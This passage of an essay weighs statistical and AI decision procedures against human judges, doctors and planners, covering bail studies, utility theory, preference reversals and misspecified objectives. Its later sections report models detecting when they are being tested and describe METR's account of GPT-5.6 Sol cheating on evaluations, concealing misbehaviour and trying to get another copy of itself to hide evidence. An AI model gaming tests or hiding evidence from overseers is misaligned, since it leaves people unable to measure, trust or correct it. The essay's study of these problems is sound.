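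Feng and colleagues therefore compare the program with each doctor separately. Their data come from free health checks in China for couples planning a pregnancy, and include both the doctors' diagnoses and how the pregnancies turned out. The typical doctor had made only about 400 diagnoses, so her measured true and false positive rates depended partly on luck. After allowing for this, Feng and colleagues concluded that the program outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. On a separate set of cases, replacing those doctors with the program and keeping the rest raised the true positive rate by 46.6% and cut the false positive rate by 10.1%. Comparing doctors individually is more useful than a verdict on doctors in general. But the method assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to all her patients, so a doctor who had good reasons to vary her threshold would look worse than she was.

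Bail studies share a problem with the Pennsylvania parole research, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem in probabilities. Let Y = 1 mean the event happens, X be the recorded facts, and D = 1 mean the judge released the person. The court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the event given the facts. A program that learns only from released people estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance given the facts *and* the judge's decision to release.

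Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases the 60 who seem reliable in court, and 10% of them miss their court date. Of the 40 she jails, 40% would have missed theirs. The true rate for the whole group is 22%, but the program will put it at 10% because it has outcomes only for the defendants who were released. A court that jails anyone whose risk is above 20% would release all 100 if it relied on that estimate. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions (2026)* tries five ways of filling in the missing outcomes, and warns that every available method depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

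### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around the problem. They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 who went before a judge for a bail decision. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, which made the standard unusually clear. Using data on defendants whom the judges had released, the researchers trained a program to predict missed court dates from age, current charge and criminal record. For convenience the paper calls a missed court date a "crime", so its headline figures on crime refer to missed court dates.

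The judges released 48.5% of the defendants the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. This doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because they might have seen it and still thought jail too harsh.

To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges at the same courthouse see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 829 of every 1,000 defendants, and the next fifth released 763, so the second group jailed 66 more. If the second group had ranked defendants as the program did, it could have found all 66 among the riskiest 120. Only about 22 of them were among those 120, and the rest were spread across the whole range of risk.

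Next, the researchers looked at the people whom the lenient judges had released. Because the records showed what each of them did, the researchers could calculate the effect of jailing 66 more per 1,000, starting with those the program rated riskiest. Missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%. The stricter judges had jailed the same number of extra people but reduced missed court dates by only 9.9%. The program could have matched that reduction by jailing 28 more per 1,000.

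This calculation doesn't require anyone to guess how a jailed person would have behaved, but it assumes that the lenient judges weren't unusually good at spotting bad risks that the program would miss. If they were, the people they released should have behaved better than apparently similar people whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for this difference and found no sign of it.

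They also estimated what would happen if the program made every decision. This required a guess about the many defendants whom the judges had jailed but the program would release. They assumed that these defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the program could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

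The judges may have had good reasons to jail people whose records looked safe. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo, which a judge can see but which isn't in the program's data. They therefore tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. Under that assumption, the program could still reduce missed court dates by roughly 14% (58.3% of the original gain) or the number of people in jail by roughly 19% (44.2% of the original gain). The 14% is better evidence for the program than the original 24.7% because it holds even under such a harsh assumption.

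The estimates also assume that the court always follows the program, which real judges might not do. And they leave out anything else a judge might care about, a practical example of Recht's objection to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these concerns. With the same number of people in jail, the program would also have reduced rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The share of jailed people who were black or Hispanic would have been 90.1% instead of 88.9%, and they report that a modified version could reduce racial disparities while still improving on the judges. They do not extend the conclusion to sentencing, where a judge must also consider retribution and remorse. They say that older studies of formulas and experts also largely ignored unseen outcomes, which makes it hard to tell how robust that evidence is.

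### Simulated cases

A researcher who invents the cases also knows the outcomes that are missing from real records. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) used 165,055 real bail decisions to build artificial ones. They fixed in advance what each defendant would do if released without payment and if required to pay bail. They also gave each defendant a hidden quality, such as an honest manner, that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour.

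Then they hid one of the two outcomes for each defendant, as happens in real life, and tried to work out how a new release policy would perform. Their method allows for the hidden quality and gives a range of plausible results. It recovered the right answer under a variety of conditions. They also found that a program could often rank defendants accurately by risk even when its risk estimates were wrong. A court could use such a program to decide whom to release first, but it wouldn't know how many to expect back in court.

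In a simulation, researchers can set the strength of the hidden quality to find out when a method fails, but they can't learn how strong that quality is in an actual courtroom.

### Fitting a model to a judge's choices

The study of radiologists and Goldberg's work on clinicians both used *policy capturing*, which means finding a formula that reproduces a person's decisions from the facts in front of them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release someone without a cash payment. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant is over 24 and whether he has missed court before.

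Decision trees with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. That figure overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first removed the cases that no good tree could predict, about 18% of the total. For Judge 4, the best tree in the first round correctly predicted 66% of all cases, while a new tree correctly predicted 92% of the remaining cases.

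Manchanda and colleagues read 100 of the removed cases and found that each involved a mistake on a form, a charge in another county, or some detail that the data left out. Two men, for example, faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, but one attack was far worse than the other. The magistrates were therefore often responding to real information that the trees lacked, which gives some support to the view that a formula will always lack a fact that matters.

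However, the magistrates followed different rules. A magistrate decided similar cases the same way about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. When the researchers applied the trees for Judge 4 and Judge 9 to the same defendants, the two sets of trees disagreed about 94% of those aged 24 or under.

Policy capturing shows what a decision-maker responds to, but testing whether the response is right requires comparing decisions with outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues did this with a model trained to predict whether New York judges would release a defendant. They simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. This did better than the judges, which suggests that much of what moved the judges away from their usual pattern was noise. The Texas cases suggest that some of it is information. Both could be true, since a judge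 may notice a real difference between two assaults and still give it too much weight.

### Letting chance choose the procedure

Randomisation deals with hidden facts more directly. If chance assigns each case to a procedure, a judge's private impressions can't make one group of cases easier than the other, at least in a large trial. A randomised trial also tests the procedure as people use it. A surgeon told one researcher that filling in the form for a risk model had taught him more about his patient's danger than the model's prediction did. Comparing his guesses with the model's predictions would miss that benefit, but a trial that randomised use of the form could detect it.

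Kosuke Imai and his colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, using a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. At a first hearing, the judge either releases the arrested person on a signed promise to return or demands cash bail. The judge saw the score and its recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains how to analyse the results even though nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved if released on such a promise.

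Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group, with these results.

| | Signature, kept to conditions | Signature, broke conditions | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| Judge with score | 585 | 135 | 280 |

Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain the same number of people who would keep to the conditions if released on a signature. With the score, the judge released 25 more of them, so 25 fewer must have faced cash bail needlessly. The score also prevented five mistaken releases. If a mistaken release is four times as bad as needless cash bail, the total loss falls by 4 × 5 + 25, or 45. The comparison doesn't depend on how many of the 280 people needed cash bail, which neither the table nor the calculation shows.

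In the real trial, the researchers found that seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, so they could only estimate a range for how well the score would have done. It generally seemed to do worse than the judge.

This is hard to reconcile with the New York result, but the two studies tested different things. The New York program used far more facts than the Wisconsin score, a simple points system. The New York simulation also held the number of people in jail constant, whereas the Wisconsin recommendations came with their own threshold for cash bail. A formula that recommends bail too often may still rank people well by risk, as with the doctors who differed only in how readily they raised an alarm.

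*Triage Score (2026)* extends this work with a second trial, in Utah, and looks for ways to improve the score. It uses generative AI to incorporate the sworn statements that explain each arrest, which contain details missing from the usual tables. Some trials have had more encouraging results. Jung and colleagues mention one in Philadelphia, where a risk tool reduced the burden of supervision on parolees without a significant rise in reoffending. Results from a single court can't show whether people usually make good use of a formula's advice.

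### A language model hears an appeal

The standard for a correct decision is less clear in an appeal than in a bail hearing, because no later event shows whether the appeal judge was right. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) therefore tested what influences a decision instead of scoring its accuracy. They reused an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 United States federal judges, giving the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The case is a war crimes appeal in four versions. The defendant appears either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it.

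Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier research decided more like the model. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success.

The 31 judges were split among four versions, with only about eight for each, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain. The task was also much narrower than an appeal, and somebody had already chosen which facts the participants would see. According to Rapoport, a law professor who discussed the experiment with a federal judge, they worked from a packet containing the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and of the statute.

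In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave a newer model, GPT-5, a case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger sues a friend who crashed while giving him a lift, and the court must decide which state's law applies. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to follow a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference could have been chance.

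For the firm rule, where most lawyers would agree on the answer, it is reasonable to conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. A looser standard exists partly to let judges respond to the circumstances, so a departure is less clearly a mistake. Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o decided like students whom few people would consider qualified to be judges. They think whether AI is the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on what a judge ought to do, which legal scholars have disputed for centuries.

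Still, the experiments make that dispute more precise, because people who think judges should temper the law with mercy now have a specific objection to GPT-4o, and people who disagree have one to the judges. Moor would advise examining the reasons for the decisions too, perhaps by having experienced lawyers assess written opinions without knowing who or what wrote them.

### When an experiment has no correct answer

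Many experiments on decision-making never establish what a correct decision would be. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Human Decision Experiments*, Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline say a test of decision quality needs four things: an uncertain fact that matters, a way of producing clues about it, a set of possible actions, and a rule for scoring each action once the fact is known. Participants must also know enough about these to work out the best action. They examined 35 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour, and found that only six gave participants enough information to do this.

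In a parole experiment, for instance, the right answer depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the experimenter doesn't specify this, two participants can disagree about the same prisoner without either making a mistake. Participants who aren't told how common reoffending is will also have to guess.

Some researchers defend the omission as realistic because people outside the laboratory also rely on their own experience. Hullman replies that participants' goals and beliefs in an experiment differ from those they have at work, so leaving the task vague doesn't reproduce real conditions.

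Her criticism is a good reason to distrust many laboratory findings about human bias, but not a reason to reject testing in general. An experimenter can state the losses and the base rate, then distinguish the ways a participant goes wrong: starting from the wrong base rate, misreading the display, failing to adjust to new evidence, or choosing badly given their beliefs. The New York study largely avoids her criticism because the law specifies what judges should predict, although it doesn't specify how high a risk justifies jail. For a career choice or a drug policy, there may be no scoring rule that everyone would accept.

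### Disasters and changing conditions

Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, argues that some systems can never pass an adequate test. His main example is a system that would launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Nobody can stage a real attack to see what it does, and its first mistake could leave no chance to correct it. Even when failure would be less terrible, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

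Thompson argues that simulation doesn't solve this because the testers use the same categories as the designers. In 1960 an American early-warning system raised an alarm after its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon. The system had worked exactly as specified. If the testers hadn't thought of the moon either, they would not have included it in a simulation. A thermostat doesn't have this problem because temperature is almost always the only thing relevant to whether the heating should be on.

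Thompson concludes that no special-purpose system should act on its own in a complex task that greatly affects people. This goes too far, and he partly retreats from it. He mentions the 1965 power failure on the American East Coast, another case in which a system followed its specification and produced a bad result, but thinks the benefits of automating the grid probably justify the risk. He also admits that society doesn't test people for the ability he demands of machines, which is to notice the unexpected. Medical schools and courts assume that their candidates have it. People, unlike a narrow program, have at least shown this ability in other parts of life. For missile launches, though, he doubts that any person or machine could reasonably make the decision in the eight minutes available. Testing can rule out such a system, but no practicable number of tests can show that it is fit for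 the task.

Test results also go out of date. The Illinois parole tables became less accurate as violation rates changed, and a language model may itself change even if conditions stay the same. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes research by Carissa Chen, who put 100 questions about the meaning of words in legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that the answers were inconsistent over time, and warns that the same commercial model might answer the same question differently within a few months. A court that relied on last year's test could, in effect, be using a different procedure from the one tested.

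The remedy is to keep testing and, where possible, to keep using the exact version that passed. Moor says that people who delegate decisions remain responsible for asking how competent the computer is, but he expects economic pressure to discourage them. New tests cost money and may give an unwelcome result.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave better during a test than afterwards. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that engineers had programmed to recognise the pattern of an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. A language model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because training rewards good performance on exercises that resemble tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported that leading models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, although less reliably than people could. This ability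 would allow a model to behave differently during a test, but it doesn't show that the model does so.

A parole formula with fixed weights gives the same file the same score whoever is watching. People can behave differently when they are watched, which has always been a problem for driving examiners.

Researchers exposed the Volkswagen cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. A court could similarly run a program on its current cases for a year without showing anyone the recommendations, then compare them with what happened. The cases would be real, so there would be no staged test for the program to detect, and no defendant would go to jail because of its recommendations. The court would still not know how the defendants its judges jailed would have behaved if released.

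## Can preferences be specified in advance?

A court can check a program's forecasts against what happened. If the program also makes the decisions, somebody must also supply it with valuations before the case arrives. A person choosing for herself can look at the options first and then work out how much she cares about each. To hand the choice to a formula, she must know what she wants in advance and write it down without leaving out anything important.

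### Measuring a utility

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a person maximises expected utility if her preferences among lotteries, or gambles with known chances, meet certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four, which in plain words are:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
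2. Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
3. Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a 30% chance of B at least as much as a 30% chance of A, provided that the other 70% leads to the same thing in both lotteries. The same goes for any other percentage.

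Continuity also provides a way to measure utilities. Suppose someone's favourite holiday would be in Cardiff, her second choice is Bangkok and her last is Amsterdam. Give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. Then offer her either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery between the other two, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0, or 0.75, so Bangkok's utility is 0.75 as well. (The parole threshold can be used in the same way: a board member who is indifferent about releasing a man with a 20% risk must think a wrongful release four times as bad as a needless detention.)

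The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, and the new numbers would describe the same preferences. One person's utilities therefore can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. Two people could both put Bangkok three quarters of the way up the scale, even if one would love to live in Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the other two cities. A parole board has to weigh a prisoner's loss against a victim's, and it can't learn how to do that by asking each of them about gambles.

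Many people's preferences break the fourth condition. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices much like these, in which a draw picks one of 100 tickets:

- $2,400 for certain, or a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one.
- A lottery that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets, or one that pays $2,500 on 33.

Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Let u be the person's utility function, with u($0) = 0. The first choice implies that u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400), which simplifies to

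0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500).

The second choice implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both answers. A program that maximised expected utility would have to go against one of them.

### The money pump

Defenders of the theory reply that people should correct such preferences, because inconsistency can cost them money. Their best-known argument is about transitivity. Suppose a collector owns painting A. She likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but prefers A to C. A dealer offers her B for A, and then C for B, and she accepts both swaps. Since she prefers A to C, she will then pay, say, $10 to swap C for A. She now has A again and $10 less, and the dealer can repeat the swaps.

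The collector could avoid this by noticing what the dealer was doing, and most people never meet such a dealer. The argument is stronger for someone writing a program, because a program may make thousands of trades, and anyone who found the flaw could exploit it until the program's owners noticed. But people who are told to be consistent still have to decide which of their conflicting preferences to give up.

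### Two bets

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested whether people have the same preferences when someone asks about them in a different way. Their best-known pair of bets, with the amounts in dollars, is:

- The safer bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1. Its expected value is 35/36 × 4 − 1/36 × 1, or $3.86.
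- The riskier bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50. Its expected value is 11/36 × 16 − 25/36 × 1.50, or $3.85.

As Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) summarise the result, people tended to choose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but set a higher minimum selling price on the riskier one. Someone with a single utility function would ask more for the bet they would rather play.

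Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments with pairs of this kind. The table gives the share of choices that participants later contradicted with their prices.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, then priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, then priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
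| 14 students, selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers would have produced reversals in both directions about equally often. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment they rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and those who chose the safer bet averaged about 3.1 whether or not they later contradicted themselves.

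Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to how people work out each answer. When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. This hardly affects the price of a bet that almost always pays $4, but it leads people to greatly overprice a bet that might pay $16. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more.

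The students in the third experiment had several chances to be consistent. The experimenter explained why it was in their interest to name their true prices, asked for every choice and every price three times, and reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. One student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safer bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and then 550. At his final prices, he would buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for 400, losing 150 points without playing either bet.

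The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve such conflicts. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the experimenter described a money pump, and two refused. One student who had noticed that he was using two different methods said of them, "I wouldn't change them."

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods had caused the reversals. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments they designed to discredit the finding as applied to economics. The reversals persisted, as Collins and James (2015) note, although Cox and Grether (1996) made them less common by having people price the bets repeatedly in auctions.

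Slovic (1995) concludes more generally, in *The construction of preference*, that if two equally reasonable ways of asking produce different rankings, it is unclear in what sense the person had a preference before anyone asked. On the view Slovic describes, people often construct a preference while answering rather than report one they already have. The auctions fit this view to some extent, since people who gain experience with a kind of choice may settle on a way of making it.

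The bets make reversals easy to find because they have almost the same expected value and nobody loses much by taking the wrong one. Everyone prefers winning $16 to winning $4, however the question is put. But designers have the most trouble obtaining valuations that are close and unfamiliar. A parole board might give one ratio of losses if asked how risky a prisoner it would release, and another if asked how many needless detentions would be as bad as one assault. Whoever programmed the formula would have to pick one, and the choice could determine whether hundreds of prisoners were released.

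### Careers that are hard to compare

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Some economists treat this as trivially true because they define a preference as whatever a person chooses, and she has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, and people don't seem to have such a judgement about every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

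Suppose a graduate could become a nurse or a professional cellist. She has thought hard about both, and neither seems better to her. Someone then offers her the same nursing job with $500 more a year. She prefers this to the original nursing job, but it still doesn't seem better than the cello. If nursing and the cello had been equally good to her, the extra $500 would have made her prefer nursing, so they weren't equal. Philosophers call this the small improvement test, and call options that pass it *incommensurable*.

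A few philosophers think that one career is always at least as good as the other and that the graduate just doesn't know which. Wang (2026) disagrees in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, because the choice could remain hard even if the graduate knew exactly how each life would go. The dispute makes little immediate difference to someone writing a formula, who can't fill in the missing number either way.

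The usual formal reply is to give her several utility functions, one for each weighting of her aims that she finds acceptable, and let a program act only where they all agree. Suppose she scores each job out of ten for security and for music, and has two such functions. One weights security at 0.4 and music at 0.6, and the other reverses these weights.

| Job | Security | Music | Security 0.4, music 0.6 | Security 0.6, music 0.4 |
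|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Nurse, slightly better paid | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Cellist | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Part-time nurse in a semi-professional orchestra | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The functions rank nursing and the cello in different orders, with or without the extra pay, as the test requires. Each ranks the fourth job above the others, so a program could recommend it without having to choose between the functions.

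Somebody still has to decide which weights are acceptable. With security weights from 0.4 to 0.6, neither nursing nor the cello ranks higher until the cello's security score rises from 3 to about 4.7, and at that point the cello does. A range is easier for the graduate to supply than a single weight, but she probably has no such exact boundary in mind. A person with gaps in her preferences can also lose out in trades. She might swap the better-paid nursing post for the cello, and later the cello for the ordinary nursing post, without accepting anything she thought worse than what she had. She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up, so a program with several utility functions would need to keep a record of its past trades.

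Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices at all, because their designers built them to optimise. In outline:

1. An agent with several objectives usually gives each a weight and adds up the results. Every pair of options then has a better one or a tie, so the agent will never find two options incommensurable.
2. Alternatively, it can find the options that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. This keeps both nursing and the cello on the list.
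3. But it would also keep both options in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the second option includes cake. An agent that uses this method can't tell a hard choice from an easy one.

The argument works against an agent that relies on either method alone, but it doesn't show that a program can't recognise hard choices. Wang even suggests a remedy much like the table above, a set of slightly different reward functions with a rule of unanimity. The argument also doesn't apply directly to language models. A language model can easily describe a choice as hard, but Wang thinks it is then playing the part of a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of its own. A user who only wants a warning may not care, as long as the model gives it in the right cases.

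Training a model to do that would be difficult. If someone goes to Lisbon when he could have gone to Barcelona, the record doesn't show whether he preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily because he had no preference, or had no preference at first but came to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. Wang doubts that asking people to label their hard choices would help much, because most people can't reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

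### What the objective leaves out

Even someone with settled and complete preferences may fail to write them all down. In a 1960 essay on automation, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine that acts too fast for them to step in had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that plays war games and advises a country on how to fight. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may recommend a policy that counts as a win under those rules but destroys the nation.

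Leaving out one aim can do damage. Suppose a town has 100 units of money to divide, spending a on roads and b on parks, and the value to its residents is √a + √b. Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on roads or parks adds less value than the one before. The town tells a program to maximise a and forgets to mention parks.

| Spent on roads | Spent on parks | Program's score | Value to residents |
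|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

If the town starts with only 10 units on roads, the program makes residents better off until it reaches an even split. After that, the same instruction makes them worse off, while the program's score keeps rising. Anyone who tested the program only on its first few changes would think the objective was good.

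*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. A person wants more of each of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. She gives a machine a proxy objective that covers only some of the features, and the machine raises its score as far as the resources allow. Under two conditions, the outcome's value to her eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the proxy includes and wherever the machine starts.

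The first condition is that for every level of value u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u is *compact*, which here means roughly that any state far enough out in any direction is either infeasible or worth less than u. This holds, for instance, if value and resource use both add up feature by feature, the resources needed for an extra unit of a feature never shrink towards zero, and each feature adds less and less value per unit of resources as it grows. The second condition is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to cause the damage.

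In the town, spending on parks can't go below zero, so the second condition fails and residents never do worse than 10. If the program could also borrow on the town's behalf, and nobody had told it to count debt, the loss could be far greater.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply their model to a website that recommends articles or videos. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it began. The same happens when the objective includes any other pair of the four features.

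The theorem assumes that the machine pursues its objective to the limit. Most systems don't go nearly that far, often because their owners notice something wrong, so the theorem doesn't mean that every incomplete objective ends in disaster. The theorem also matters much more for systems that act than for ones that only predict. A parole formula that predicts arrests may misjudge some prisoners, but it can't change how many arrests there are, whereas an agent told to reduce arrests could advise the police to patrol less.

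### Eleven hours or 270

A software test from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR wants to know how well a model solves problems, but an automatic scorer can only check whether the model's answer passes, so passing is a proxy objective.

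GPT-5.6 Sol often passed without solving the problem. On one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed tests it was not supposed to see, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR counts a model as cheating when it gains by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

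| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, and counting the attempt as a failure hides this.

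METR could have written fuller instructions, and it thinks the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. This would help with methods nobody had thought to forbid. It wouldn't necessarily help when the task had already ruled a method out and the model used it anyway. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

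### Learning preferences during use

If people can't state their preferences fully at the start, a system could learn them as it goes along. It could watch what people do, accept corrections, or ask which of two results they prefer. A common method for using such comparisons assumes that the chance of someone choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))),

where e is about 2.718. If the utilities are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's is higher by 1, it is about 73%. The program looks for the utilities that make people's recorded choices most likely. A record split evenly between A and B will therefore make it treat them as equal, even if the people who chose were torn between incommensurable options, or half of them strongly preferred A and the other half B.

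Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who can replace the machine's objective at regular intervals or switch the machine off. Without further assumptions, these powers guarantee nothing. The machine might sacrifice a huge amount of something she forgot to mention for a tiny gain in its score before she can react, so the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

A better result follows if the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an omitted feature only when this frees resources for the features in its objective. At each check the person works out which features now bring the most value per unit of resources, and puts those in the objective. Small enough changes are then certain to make her better off.

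In the town, this means telling the program to increase spending on roads when roads have less than half the money. Suppose the program starts with 10 units on roads and 90 on parks. If the council checks after every 10 units moved, it will stop the program at the best split. If it checks after 60, it will find 70 units on roads, which is past the best split but still better than the start. If it checks only after 90, all the money will have gone to roads and the value will have fallen from 12.6 to 10. The guarantee therefore depends on the machine changing things slowly compared with how quickly people can respond, which is close to Wiener's worry about machines that act too fast.

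Another proposal is to forbid the machine to change anything its objective doesn't mention. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, combining this rule with regular updates to the objective eventually leads to the best possible state. However, a machine can't easily avoid changing many things that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

Both methods also require the person to see what the machine has done and be able to change its instructions. METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, and that OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. A council that received false accounts of the parks budget would keep approving the wrong objective. METR did find it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared the incidents.

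Some researchers, including Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, would make the machine uncertain about people's preferences, which gives it a reason to ask. Suppose the graduate is choosing only between ordinary nursing and the cello, without the extra pay or the orchestra. If a program thinks each of her two sets of weights is equally likely to be right, both careers have an average score of 5.5. If it asks first and she knows the answer, it can recommend the career that scores 6 under the correct weights, so asking is worth half a point, less whatever trouble it causes her.

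The calculation assumes that she already has an answer. If she finds both sets of weights acceptable, she hasn't yet settled on either, so there is no preference for the program to find. Its question may prompt her to decide, but the wording could then influence her decision, as it did with the bets. Asking how much salary she would give up to play the cello may lead to a different choice from asking which job she would rather have.

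## Can contingencies be specified in advance?

Suppose the graduate settles how much she cares about music and security. A program that managed her career would still need instructions for what to do if she developed arthritis or the orchestra closed. To hand over her decisions completely, she would need a plan that specified the right option in every circumstance that might matter.

If 30 yes-or-no facts could affect a decision, there are 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible combinations. A committee that settled one combination every second, day and night, would take 34 years to settle them all. Ten more facts would multiply the work by 1,024.

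A weighted sum, like Burgess's points, gives an answer in all billion cases, so these numbers are less of a problem for formal procedures than they seem. But nobody has checked more than a few of those answers, and a simple sum assumes that each fact counts the same way whatever the others are. A fever may be a reason to postpone an operation if the patient has flu and a reason to hurry if he has appendicitis, so any fixed weight for fever will be wrong for one of them. A statistician can add a weight for each of the 435 pairs of facts, but however many weights she adds, the formula can't respond to a fact that isn't among the original thirty.

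### Small worlds

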